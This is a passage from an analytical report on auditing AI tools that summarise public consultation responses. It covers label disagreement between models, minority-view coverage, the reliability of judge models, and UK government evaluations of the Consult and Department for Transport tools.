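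The researchers caution that these figures exaggerate the gap because the index compares the exact wording of labels, so "reduced food access" and "reduces food access" count as different themes. Their comment-by-comment results may have a similar problem. On 78.3% of comments, the four models gave at least three different framings, which the study calls deep disagreement. In one example, the models labelled a comment "reduced access", "access loss", "access concerns" and "food access" under one version of the prompt. Most analysts would probably group at least the first two together. When the researchers used software to group labels with similar meanings in a smaller sample, the models' labels still tended to fall into different groups, so the disagreement is real, but the 0.03 is a poor measure of its size.

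The overlap of 0.13 within a model is also hard to interpret because each prompt version ran only once, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the variation came from the new wording rather than chance.

Giving the models a fixed list of themes made them more consistent. In a second experiment, each model ran ten times, choosing from the experts' 17 categories.

| Model | Labels it invented (average per run) | Stance accuracy with its own labels | Theme accuracy with the experts' list |
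|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 232 | 93.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 237 | 92.7% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 162 | 94.3% | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 137 | 95.6% | 41% |

With the experts' list, all four models chose the same argument for 29.9% of comments, up from 1.4%. Deep disagreement fell to 12.4%. But the models still split between two arguments on nearly half of the comments.

Mistral did best on stance and worst on themes. Its lead on stance was only a few comments out of 150, but the 29-point gap on themes is large. An organiser who chose a model for its stance accuracy could easily pick the worst one for themes.

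Each model's theme accuracy varied little over its ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points or less. This is fairly good evidence that a fixed list gives stable totals across runs, but weaker evidence that individual comments are coded consistently, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Two features of the design limit what the results show about consultation tools. The models had to choose one main argument per comment, so two models that both identified costs and lack of space would count as disagreeing if they ranked them differently. A tool that can assign several themes would avoid some of these disagreements. Also, 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters, so a single disagreement about a popular letter may count dozens of times.

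### Forty comments, labelled twice

Najera and colleagues also tested what happens when labellers see one another's answers. They chose 40 comments, ten each from those on which the models had agreed, split two ways, disagreed deeply or disagreed about stance. They left out duplicate campaign letters. The four models and one person labelled every comment independently. The researchers then gave each model all four models' labels and let it revise its own. The person saw the models' labels from both rounds.

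GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed 9 of their 40 labels, always to something close to another model's first label. Llama and Mistral each changed 17. The person changed 21, moving 12 to a framing that a model had already used and 9 to a new one. These counts depend on how strictly the software groups similar labels, and the researchers found no principled way to choose that strictness.

Seeing other answers did not make the labels converge. One short comment supported the rule because it would help "food deserts", areas with few shops selling fresh food. The first round produced two framings of this comment and the second produced four. In another case, the person had labelled a trainee dietitian's comment as being about the health of poorer people. After reading a passage one model had quoted, the person decided this was too narrow and changed the label to the health of the whole population.

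The study did not assess which labels were better, and one person is too few to represent human readers. Still, that person revised more than half of the labels after seeing the models' answers, which is a good reason to use blind review.

### What a reproducibility rule should require

Two lists of themes can differ without either being wrong, so an outsider who reruns a consultation with another model and gets different themes has not shown that the original was wrong. A rule can reasonably require that outsiders be able to retrace the original run and that the organiser show how much the result varies.

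| Item | What the organiser should fix and publish |
|---|---|
| Submissions | A hash of the file, the order of the submissions and the division into batches |
| Model | The exact version and numerical precision, with a hash of the weights if they are public |
| Server | The type of GPU, the server software and whether it uses batch-invariant kernels |
| Prompts | Every prompt in full, including the final list of themes |
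| Random choices | The temperature and the seeds, chosen by someone other than the operator |
| Outputs | Every batch summary, draft theme list and label, and every human edit |
| Runs | The number of runs, set in advance, and the results of all of them |

Publishing the prompts also lets outsiders find mistakes in them. The prompt that Najera and colleagues published for their second experiment lists 17 categories, but later includes an instruction for comments that fit none of the "20 rubric definitions above". The mismatch may have had no effect.

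The choice of model affects how much work this takes. If the organiser uses an open model and publishes the submissions, an auditor can do the token check herself, and the organiser only has to keep the log. With a closed model, the auditor depends on the supplier to provide proofs and keep the old version available. If the supplier does neither, the stored outputs are the only evidence of the run.

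The number of runs should depend on how rare a failure the organiser wants to find. If a theme drops out of one run in ten, 29 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one without it. If it drops out of one run in three, eight runs are enough. The organiser can then publish the first run and say in how many of the others each theme appeared. The runs need different seeds and batch orders, because otherwise they will all give the same text and the organiser won't learn how fragile it is.

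Strict repeatability can hide that fragility. If the logged seed produces one of the rare runs that omit a concern, everyone who repeats the run exactly will get the same omission, and the match will appear to confirm the summary.

A stable aggregator can also be wrong. If its fixed batches happen to favour the less common concern, as in the earlier example of noise and cost, it will give the wrong answer in the same words every time, with a valid proof, and only someone who reads the submissions can discover the error.

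## Experiments on whose views AI summaries cover

A summary that comes out the same on every run can still omit some people's views. To test for this, researchers collect opinions themselves, ask a model to summarise them, and compare the summary with each opinion. Checking hundreds of opinions by hand takes a long time, so researchers often use a second model as the judge. The results are then only as reliable as that model's judgments.

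### DeliberationBank

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 people in the US, 300 for each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open, such as how AI has changed people's lives. The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people to rate 750 summaries that five models had written from these opinions. The opinions and ratings make up the DeliberationBank dataset.

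Each rater wrote an opinion on the question, read a summary of other people's opinions, and rated it from 1 to 5 on four points:

- **Representativeness:** how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it gives.
- **Neutrality:** whether it presents a balanced view.
- **Policy approval:** whether the rater would want policymakers to use it.

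The raters had not contributed to the summaries they rated. If a rater's view was missing from a summary, the model might have dropped it, or none of the contributors might have held it.

The researchers used 3,600 of these ratings to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then had 18 models summarise sets of 10 to 300 of the original opinions, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion in its set. This avoids the problem with the human raters, because every opinion used for scoring was in the summariser's input.

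The scores run from 0 to 1, but the researchers rescaled human ratings so that a 1 became 0.25 and a 5 became 0.75. GPT-5-Mini scored highest at 0.622, or about 4.0 on the raters' scale, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored lowest at 0.550, or about 3.4. Models generally did better on questions where people made similar points, such as one about tipping, than on questions that drew scattered answers, such as whether being an influencer is a proper profession.

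Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models fail to make use of larger collections. Another explanation may be that 100 answers to one question already contain most of the common views, which leaves little room for the average score to improve. The average can't show which explanation is right because rare views barely affect it. If a summary dropped a view held by 1% of people, and their ratings fell from 5 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.005, which is about the margin of error on each model's score.

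### Minority opinions

To look at minority views directly, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions partly by asking respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's in the US. They also used software that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The software divided the tariff answers by stance and the AI answers into eight topics, then picked out the roughly 10% of opinions in each group that were furthest from their neighbours.

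The table gives the gap in representativeness between minority opinions and the rest.

| Question | People who said they were in a minority | Opinions that the software marked as unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | 0.03 on average |
| How AI has changed lives | About 0.02 | 0.04 on average |

A gap of 0.08 is about six-tenths of a point on the five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 is less than two-tenths. When the researchers compared randomly chosen opinions with the rest, using groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The minority gaps are therefore too consistent to be explained by group size, although most are small.

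Fewer than one in ten of the people picked out by either method were picked out by both. In a consultation, most people would take "minority" to mean the smaller camp, which neither method measures. Suppose 20% of respondents support the tariffs. The software flags unusual arguments within each camp, so it treats a supporter with an ordinary argument as part of the majority. The survey question misses any supporter who believes most of the country agrees with them.

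The judge may also account for some of the gap. One person who claimed a minority view wrote that the effect of tariffs was unclear and that more data was needed. Such a hesitant answer may be hard to match with any summary. DeliberationJudge was trained mainly on common opinions, so it may give unusual ones low scores whatever the summary contains. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out, because those groups contain mostly common opinions. A more direct test would be to add a missing view to a summary by hand and see whether the judge's scores for people who hold that view rise.

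The prompt also matters. Zhu and colleagues asked for "an overall summary" with percentages instead of head counts, and did not mention minority views. An organiser who asks for minority views might get better coverage. In *REFER* (2025), one prompt has a model work out how often each opinion occurs, another has it compare a draft summary with those frequencies, and a third has it revise the draft. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that extracting frequencies first can improve minority coverage in larger models but works less reliably in smaller ones, which may get the frequencies wrong. An auditor can at least check the frequencies against a sample of the input.

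*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes choosing a balanced subset of opinions before giving any to the model. This may keep the majority view from crowding out the rest, but the auditor would also have to check which opinions the selection removed.

Prompting does not reliably remove bias from summaries. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested ways to reduce political bias in summaries of several news articles. It found that no single approach fixed every kind of bias, and that the same prompt could help one model more than another.

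Bias may also be too slight to show in any one summary. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) distinguishes fairness in a single summary from fairness across a collection. A ministry could publish 50 summaries that each look reasonable, even though nearly all of them give business groups slightly too much space. An auditor would find this bias only by comparing summaries from many consultations.

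### Input order

In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to input order as a finding, but the test in their appendix found no meaningful effect. Other work suggests that order can matter a good deal. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal, who sorted tweets by dialect and found that summaries could favour whichever group came first. It also describes a 2023 study in which models answered questions better when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long input than when it was in the middle.

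These results can all be true. Shuffling opinions spreads each camp evenly through the input, so no group benefits from being first, whereas sorting puts one camp at the front. Real consultations are often partly sorted, because a campaign's letters tend to arrive in the same week and trade bodies may write just before the deadline. Average scores can also hide order effects, since one group's gain can cancel another's loss.

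*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) studied debates, where the order is fixed and summaries can underrepresent speakers because of when they spoke. Summarising in stages reduced this bias compared with summarising the whole debate at once. In a consultation, however, summarising in batches can drop points that are spread thinly across the batches. The study also found that differences in how the summaries represented parties came mainly from omissions rather than misrepresentation of what speakers had said, so an auditor who checks only the sentences in a summary would miss most of this bias.

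### How far to trust a judge model

General-purpose language models were poor judges on Zhu and colleagues' held-out ratings. The correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. DeliberationJudge reached 0.50 on representativeness, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5 given five worked examples. DeliberationJudge also takes about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the general-purpose models took more than 8.

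A correlation of 0.50 means the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest is probably noise, because two people with the same opinion may rate the same summary differently, and that noise would prevent any judge from reaching a correlation of 1.

An auditor comparing summarisers needs a judge that ranks them correctly, even if single ratings are noisy. Zhu and colleagues checked this on the five models whose summaries people had rated. For representativeness, the rank correlation between the judge's order and the human order was 0.60. This is weak evidence that the judge ranks models as people do, because with only five models a random order would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

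DeliberationJudge did even worse on new topics. The researchers repeated the process with two questions it had not seen in training, one about banning phones in schools and one about flexible working. Its correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 on informativeness. (These are rank correlations, which differ slightly from the measure used for the 0.50.) The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on the same ratings, and its correlations fell sharply on the new questions too. Nearly every consultation covers a new question, so an auditor who wanted to use a judge like this would first have to collect human ratings on the topic.

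Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that such a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

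*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. A hundred would be equivalent to about 4.6, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 4.8. The researchers also found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

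Kohli (2026) got a worse result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. The models mainly judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking whether a summary contains somebody's point.

A judge is most likely to make the same mistakes as a summariser when both come from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrated less accurate models, particularly ones from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate even with those of decision models, a different kind of judge. None of these four studies tested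 summaries of public input, so they don't show how often a judge overlooks an omission, but they give good reason to expect that it will sometimes overlook the same points as the summariser.

One such blind spot may be personal experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that models wrote on proposed US rules with comments from the public. About 60% of the claims in the models' comments were procedural, compared with 16% in the public's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on personal experience. *DOCKET* suggests that a summarising tool would have the same bias, though writing a comment is a different task from summarising one. If so, a summary might leave out a carer's account of missed hospital appointments, and a judge model might not notice the omission.

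DeliberationJudge has some protection against this because it learned from people's ratings. But all the summaries in its training data came from models. If raters tended to accept the usual emphasis of model summaries, the judge would have learned to accept it too.

### Calculating representation for a slate of questions

De and colleagues avoid asking a model for its opinion of a slate. They audited 12 expert panels from three online deliberations, in which participants proposed questions and there was time for only 7 to 11 of them. Their standard is justified representation, under which any group large enough to deserve a place on the slate should find something there that represents it. They calculate a score in four steps:

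1. Software turns every question into an embedding. It estimates a participant's rating of any question from its similarity to the one that participant proposed.
2. Each participant's rating of the slate is their rating of the question on it that suits them best.
3. For each proposed question and each possible rating level, the software counts the participants who rate that question above the level and everything on the slate at or below it.
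4. It divides the largest count by the number of people who deserve one place.

A score below 1 means that no neglected group is large enough to deserve a question. One panel had 293 participants and 11 questions, so a group of about 27 people deserved one. The moderators' slate scored 2.23, which means that it did not serve a group of about 60 people who shared an interest in a question.

| Source of the slate | Average score over 12 panels | Panels with a score above 1 |
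|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions | 1.25 | 12 |
| Human moderators | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 slates | 0.82 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 slates | 0.44 | 0 |
| Optimisation software choosing from participants' questions | 0.37 | 0 |

The last two methods had an advantage because the software searched for the slate with the lowest score and the researchers picked the best GPT-4o slate by the same score. A fairer comparison is between the moderators' slates and the average GPT-4o slate, since neither was optimized for the score. GPT-4o did better in ten of the twelve panels, and the difference was negligible in one of the other two. This is reasonable evidence that models can represent participants' questions at least as well as moderators do. But moderators may also consider whether the experts can answer a question, which the score doesn't measure.

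The best of 100 GPT-4o slates beat the optimisation software in three panels, tied with it in three and lost in six. Picking the best run this way is much less suspicious when the operator has announced the measure beforehand and anyone can recalculate it.

This audit depends on the embeddings, though it has no judge that good writing could sway. De and colleagues tested three embedding models on pairs of questions from the website Quora, some of which people had marked as duplicates. The models rated a duplicate pair as more similar than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time. Embeddings can therefore usually identify two questions with the same meaning, but the test doesn't show that someone who asked one question would be satisfied with a similar one. "Will the new voting system cost too much?" and "Will the new voting system save money?" may have close embeddings, although the people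 who ask them probably have different worries.

The embedding model can also change the score considerably. In one panel from 2024, a slate scored 0.29 with the model that the software had used to choose it and 0.86 with another. Every slate chosen this way scored below 1 with all three models, so the verdicts did not change.

### Tests that an auditor can run

**Planted views.** An auditor can add a view to a test copy of the submissions, run the aggregator on it, and check whether the view appears in the synthesis. She knows exactly how many submissions contain the view, without relying on a judge's estimate. Researchers test for position bias in a similar way. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving a model a set of documents, only one of which contains the answer to a question, and moving that document through every position.

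Suppose the organiser has promised to report every concern that at least 5% of people raise. The auditor could make 50 of the 1,000 submissions in a test file about access for guide dogs, then run the aggregator 29 times with different seeds. That many runs would very probably expose a failure that happens one time in ten. If the concern is missing from a third of the summaries, she has found a fault without having to argue about interpretation. She can then find out what the aggregator misses by varying the planted submissions, such as by making some hesitant and others firm, or by replacing legal points with personal stories.

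An auditor can start with a real concern that readers have found in, say, 8% of submissions, and remove some of those submissions at random until the concern appears in only 5%, 2% or 1%. This would be better than adding fifty copies of one sentence, which would be too easy to spot, or text from a language model, which may lack the variety of real letters. The auditor also needs the organiser to run the real pipeline on the test file without special treatment. The test measures how the aggregator usually behaves and can't prove that the published synthesis is complete, so she still has to read a sample of the actual submissions.

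The auditor can use the same file to test a judge model. She gives the judge two versions of a summary that differ only in whether they mention the planted concern. If the judge's scores for the 50 people who raised the concern hardly differ between the two versions, it can't detect that omission and she shouldn't use it for this purpose.

**Shuffled order.** The auditor runs the aggregator several times with the submissions in different orders. She also needs several runs in the original order with different seeds, because some themes will appear in only some runs by chance. To look for the effect Olabisi and Agrawal found, she should also try putting all the supporters first, then all the opponents first. Reordering the whole file also changes which submissions share a batch, so she can separate the effects of order and batch makeup by first shuffling only within batches.

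**Ratings by contributors.** Contributors know what they meant by their submissions, and they don't share a language model's training. Participants judged the statements in the Habermas Machine study, which involved 5,734 UK residents. More than 56% of them preferred the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the evidence that minorities influenced the winning statements holds only on average, so it doesn't guarantee that they influenced any particular group's statement.

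To find omissions, an auditor should ask contributors about coverage rather than approval. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that critics commonly want participants to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. The auditor could ask a random sample of contributors to point to the sentence in the summary that covers their main point. If 30 out of 200 can't find one, she reads those 30 submissions for a shared concern. If ten of them share one, it probably affects about 5% of all contributors, or 500 people in a consultation of 10,000. People who feel ignored may be more likely to reply, so she should check the figure against a blind reading of submissions.

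Contributors may also see their own point in a vague sentence. To measure this, the organiser can randomly split the submissions in half, run the aggregator on each half, and show each contributor one of the two summaries without saying which half it came from. People with common views should find their points in either summary, but people with rare views should find theirs more often in the one that used their submission. If they don't, either the aggregator is dropping rare views or contributors are too generous in judging what counts as their point. The auditor can tell which by reading the sentences the contributors pointed to.

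## Government evaluations of consultation analysis tools

The closest thing to an official audit of an AI aggregator is a set of evaluations that UK government teams published in 2025. The teams had built two consultation analysis tools and compared the tools' theme labels with labels chosen by people. Both tools are type (b): a model proposes themes, officials edit the list, and the model labels each response. The evaluations show that officials usually accept the labels, but they are weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because in most of the tests people saw the tool's answer before giving their own.

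### Consult and the benefits consultation

The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult. The tool proposes themes from all available responses to a question and condenses them into a shorter list for policy officials to edit and sign off. Once the model labels the responses by theme, a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

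In 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a consultation on changes to health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI tested Consult while the consultation was still open, because DWP had to decide whether to use the tool on all the responses. According to the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses in two phases. In the first, two reviewers independently checked Consult's labels on each of 1,000 responses to each of the 17 questions. In the second, one reviewer checked each response, for up to 5,000 responses per question. Reviewers saw each response beside Consult's labels and used tickboxes to change any labels they disagreed with.

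The Incubator used the F1 score to measure agreement. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. For example, if a reviewer decides that a response mentions cost and noise, but Consult labels it only with cost, Consult's recall is 0.5 because it found half of the reviewer's themes. Its precision is 1 because the one theme it found was right. F1 is then 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1), or 0.67. The Incubator averaged the scores across responses, leaving out those with no themes.

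Consult scored 0.816 against the single reviewers, who left its labels unchanged on 73% of responses. The pairs of reviewers in the first phase scored 0.710 against each other and chose identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator concluded that Consult's labelling was at least as good as a human process.

The two scores come from different phases, and officials gave more feedback on the themes in between. If the feedback made the themes clearer, two reviewers might also have agreed more often in the second phase, but nobody measured this.

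### Anchoring

People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring alone could have produced the main result of the DWP test. Suppose two reviewers receive the same ten labelled responses and each changes the labels on a different one. Each reviewer agrees with Consult on nine responses, but they agree with each other on only eight. As long as the reviewers change few labels, Consult agrees with them more than they agree with each other, even if its labels are poor. In a blind review, the same pattern would be good evidence for the tool, because the reviewers would not have started from the same labels.

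Anchoring can also affect people who check other people's work. In the Department for Transport's evaluation of its own tool, two researchers separately coded 50 responses to one question. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two other questions, each researcher coded all the responses to one question and then reviewed a tenth of the other researcher's coding. Agreement was 0.99. The questions were different and the samples were small, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap.

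The most puzzling DWP result comes from the Incubator's test of Consult on responses to three questions from a campaign on another website. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer, it scored 0.86. The Incubator calls this a marked improvement but does not explain it. The themes may have become clearer, the reviewers may have learned the task, or they may have started accepting more of Consult's labels. Without a second reviewer in the later phase, nobody can tell which.

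These results also show that reviewers don't always defer to the tool. They often overruled it in the first phase, and in the main test they added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so they were looking beyond the labels they had been given. But they worked quickly, taking a median of 19 seconds per response. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which take about eight seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That left little time to consider a list that often had ten or more themes.

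The Incubator could have measured anchoring by giving half the reviewers the same responses with no themes selected. It could also have added some wrong labels on purpose and counted how many the reviewers corrected. Researchers used the same idea in the voting experiment described earlier, in which only 7% of voters noticed that a machine had changed their ballot.

### Earlier tests of Consult

A transparency record that DSIT published in May 2025 describes a smaller test, completed in November 2024, of a version that used GPT-4o. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. Consult chose the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers. The advisers agreed with each other 62% of the time. The test gave no credit for partly correct answers, which lowers all of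 these rates. This appears to be the only published test of Consult in which people chose themes without starting from its labels.

The second test used responses to the Independent Water Commission, which the government set up to review the water sector in England and Wales. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it could match either group.

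A fairer comparison uses each group's own rate, which the Incubator for AI's *Insights* page gives as 64% and 69%. Combined with the 83%, these rates imply that both groups accepted Consult's labels on about 64 + 69 − 83 = 50% of responses. Since the groups agreed on 55%, they must have made the same correction to Consult's labels on about 5%. Those are its clearest errors, and 5% is a low rate, though both groups had seen the labels first.

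In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues had six reviewers check Consult's labels on every response to a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Only one reviewer checked each response.

| Test | Did people see Consult's labels first? | Consult compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early test, 2024 | Apparently not | 62% identical | 62% identical |
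| Scotland | Yes | F1 0.76, 60% identical | Not measured |
| Water | Yes | F1 0.79 and 0.82, 64–69% identical | F1 0.74, 55% identical |
| DWP, main test | Yes | F1 0.816, 73% identical | F1 0.710, 65% identical |
| DWP campaign, first phase | Yes | F1 0.46 and 0.42 | F1 0.48 |
| DWP campaign, second phase | Yes | F1 0.86 | Not measured |
| DWP, after closing | Yes | F1 0.849, 73% identical | Not measured |

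### Missing themes and changed rankings

In Scotland, reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of responses, usually because the theme list had no suitable entry. Consult used the label 47 times, compared with 793 times for the reviewers. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to record a negative tone. But the reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's longer draft list. The themes disappeared when the software condensed that list or when officials edited it, so a test of the model's labelling alone would not have found the cause. The reviewers advised other departments to change the tool's list less.

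In the DWP test, reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of responses, and the Incubator for AI concluded that the list had missed no common theme. This reasoning, also used in the earlier test for unlisted concerns, is sound but limited. The 4.5% is an average over 17 questions, so the rate for one question could be much higher. Reviewers who start from a list may also stretch its themes to fit the responses.

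The Incubator also checked whether the reviewers' changes altered the order of the themes. The changes moved themes by half a place on average and by three places at most. The test left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because a small change in a rare theme's count can move it several places. The cut-off is reasonable, but for a question with 5,000 responses it excludes themes that up to 249 people raised. The Scottish test had no cut-off, and some themes moved five places.

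A small average change in rank can also hide an important one. On one Scottish question, themes moved by 0.4 places on average, and Makinson and colleagues report that the same three themes ranked highest, but the top two swapped places. Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 for A and 329 for B. A summary based on Consult's counts would have named A as the main concern, whereas the reviewers' counts put B first.

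Some published rankings depend on much smaller gaps. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult to help identify themes, asked people who had chosen "other" as their top priority to explain, and 361 did. It ranked climate resilience third (11%), holistic water management fourth (10%), and regulation and accountability fifth (9%). Each gap is about four people, so relabelling a few responses could reverse the order.

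### The Department for Transport's blind test

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, built the Consultation Analysis Tool. Several model runs each read the responses in a different random order and propose themes, which the software merges. After officials review the list, several models label each response, and the tool assigns a theme only if most of them choose it.

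The department tested the tool in two ways. In the blind tests, people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's output. In the live pilots, officials started from the tool's themes and labels and changed what they disagreed with.

| | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Human themes that the tool found | 75% (11 questions) | 90% (32 questions) |
| F1 for labels | 0.75 (9,098 responses) | 0.93 (720 responses) |
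| Cohen's kappa for labels | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Anchoring may explain much of the difference, but it can't be the only cause, because the two designs used different questions. Most of the blind responses came from paid online participants, and crowd-workers labelled them. The department also upgraded its models before some of the pilots. The blind F1 of 0.75, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, is still the safer guide to how the tool will do on a new consultation. Even the blind figure omits one source of error, because the tool was given themes that people had written. In normal use, any gaps in its own theme list would add to the errors.

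For theme lists, the blind test is much more informative than the pilots. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified, and its share on individual questions ranged from 57% to 85%. Another language model decided which themes matched, with an F1 of about 0.8. In the pilots, the "correct" list was the tool's own list after officials had edited it, so a theme the tool missed lowered the score only if an official noticed.

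The department also compared the tool's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. On the eight questions that crowd-workers labelled, kappa between people ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the tool scored slightly higher on every question. On a question that two trained researchers had coded separately, the researchers scored 0.77 with each other, while the tool scored 0.60 with a human coder. On a pilot question, the researchers scored 0.75 with each other, and the tool scored 0.92 with people who had seen its labels. Each comparison used only 50 responses, but the results suggest that whether a tool matches human performance depends on which people it is compared with and whether they had seen its labels.

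Both teams looked for bias against particular groups. In the DWP test, Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a health condition or disability and 0.815 for those who did not. This is reassuring, although the score would not reflect any misreading of a disabled person's response that reviewers accepted. The Department for Transport used blind labels and found that F1 differed by less than three points between the groups it could compare. Its respondents came from an online panel and included only 11 people aged 70 or over and seven with no formal qualifications.

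The department hoped that a low probability for the token "True" would show that the model was unsure of a label and that a person should check it. But the model was almost certain of every label the department tested, including those that reviewers judged wrong. The department suggests that disagreement among its models might work better, though it has not reported testing this.

### No result that would have triggered a full count

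The teams that built the tools also ran the evaluations and interpreted the results. They deserve credit for publishing unflattering figures, such as a score of 0.42 on campaign responses. The Incubator for AI notes there is no agreed definition of a good F1 score. It described 0.76 as good in Scotland and called the campaign results "sufficiently encouraging" when the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. Neither team said beforehand how low a score would have to be for officials to abandon the tool and analyse the responses by hand.

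The Incubator could have promised to follow a simple rule, under which people would label any question where Consult's F1 against blind reviewers was more than 0.05 below the reviewers' F1 against each other. The first phase of the campaign test would probably have failed this rule, since Consult's F1 against one reviewer was about 0.06 below theirs against each other, even though reviewers could see its labels.

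The main DWP test took place before the consultation closed and helped DWP decide whether to use the tool, so it was closer to certification than to an audit. After the consultation closed, one reviewer checked Consult's labels on 200 responses to each question, which was the closest thing to an audit. The F1 of 0.849 is good evidence that later responses had not made the themes out of date. But the reviewer again saw the labels, and the Incubator doesn't say whether it chose the 200 at random or what result would have counted as a failure.

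A blind audit would have required far less reading than the main DWP test, so the workload does not explain why there wasn't one. Two people could each have labelled 150 random responses to every question without seeing Consult's answers. That would have taken 5,100 readings, about a twentieth of the roughly 105,000 in the main test, or 85 hours at a minute each. The earlier section on sampling describes how an auditor could use such readings to test particular claims.

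The results also go out of date. The Department for Transport found that small changes to a prompt affected the output, and it had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it upgraded a model. In July 2026, the Incubator for AI listed no evaluation of Consult later than September 2025. By September 2026, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team was testing Consult on a few live consultations, had stopped accepting new ones and planned a wider release in 2027. The team therefore has time to test the new version blind before the release.

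### Replies to these criticisms

The strongest defence of the tools' imperfect F1 scores is that people disagree too. People in these tests often chose different themes for the same response, so an F1 of 1 is out of reach, and the Department for Transport is right that "ground truth is slippery". People also make plain mistakes. In the 2024 test of Consult, the two advisers skipped responses, misplaced labels or misread the instructions on 29 of 1,200 responses.

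The pattern of errors matters as well as the number. If 100 people each misread a few responses differently, many of their errors will cancel out in the totals, but a single model may make the same mistake thousands of times. According to the reviewers, Consult missed more themes than it wrongly added on every question in the DWP test. On the Scottish question where the top two themes swapped, one theme accounted for 84 of the 148 labels that reviewers removed. Errors like these can change the ranking of themes even when the overall F1 is as high as that between two people.

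The tools process every response. The Department for Transport points out that people sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation. Processing every response helps find rare points, which a sample can easily miss, but it helps less with counting common themes. A random sample of 1,000 responses will usually measure a theme that 20% of respondents raise to within 2.5 percentage points, or about an eighth of its size. Consult processed all the Scottish responses, but its count for theme B was 16% below the reviewers'.

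Processing a response is also different from considering it. DSIT's record mentions unresolved legal concerns about ensuring that officials read and consider every response. The Independent Water Commission had its experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. When DSIT used the software behind Consult on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff still had to read them all to write the report.

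The Incubator has published the code for Consult and for ThemeFinder, the package that generates and assigns the themes. Outsiders can read the prompts, find faults in them and run the software on their own data, which is more than most organisations offer. To check a particular consultation, however, they also need the responses, the list of themes that officials signed off and the same version of the model. According to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* page, when asked in Parliament about the water submissions, the government replied that it was for the Commission to decide whether to publish them.

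## Independent re-analysis of official summaries

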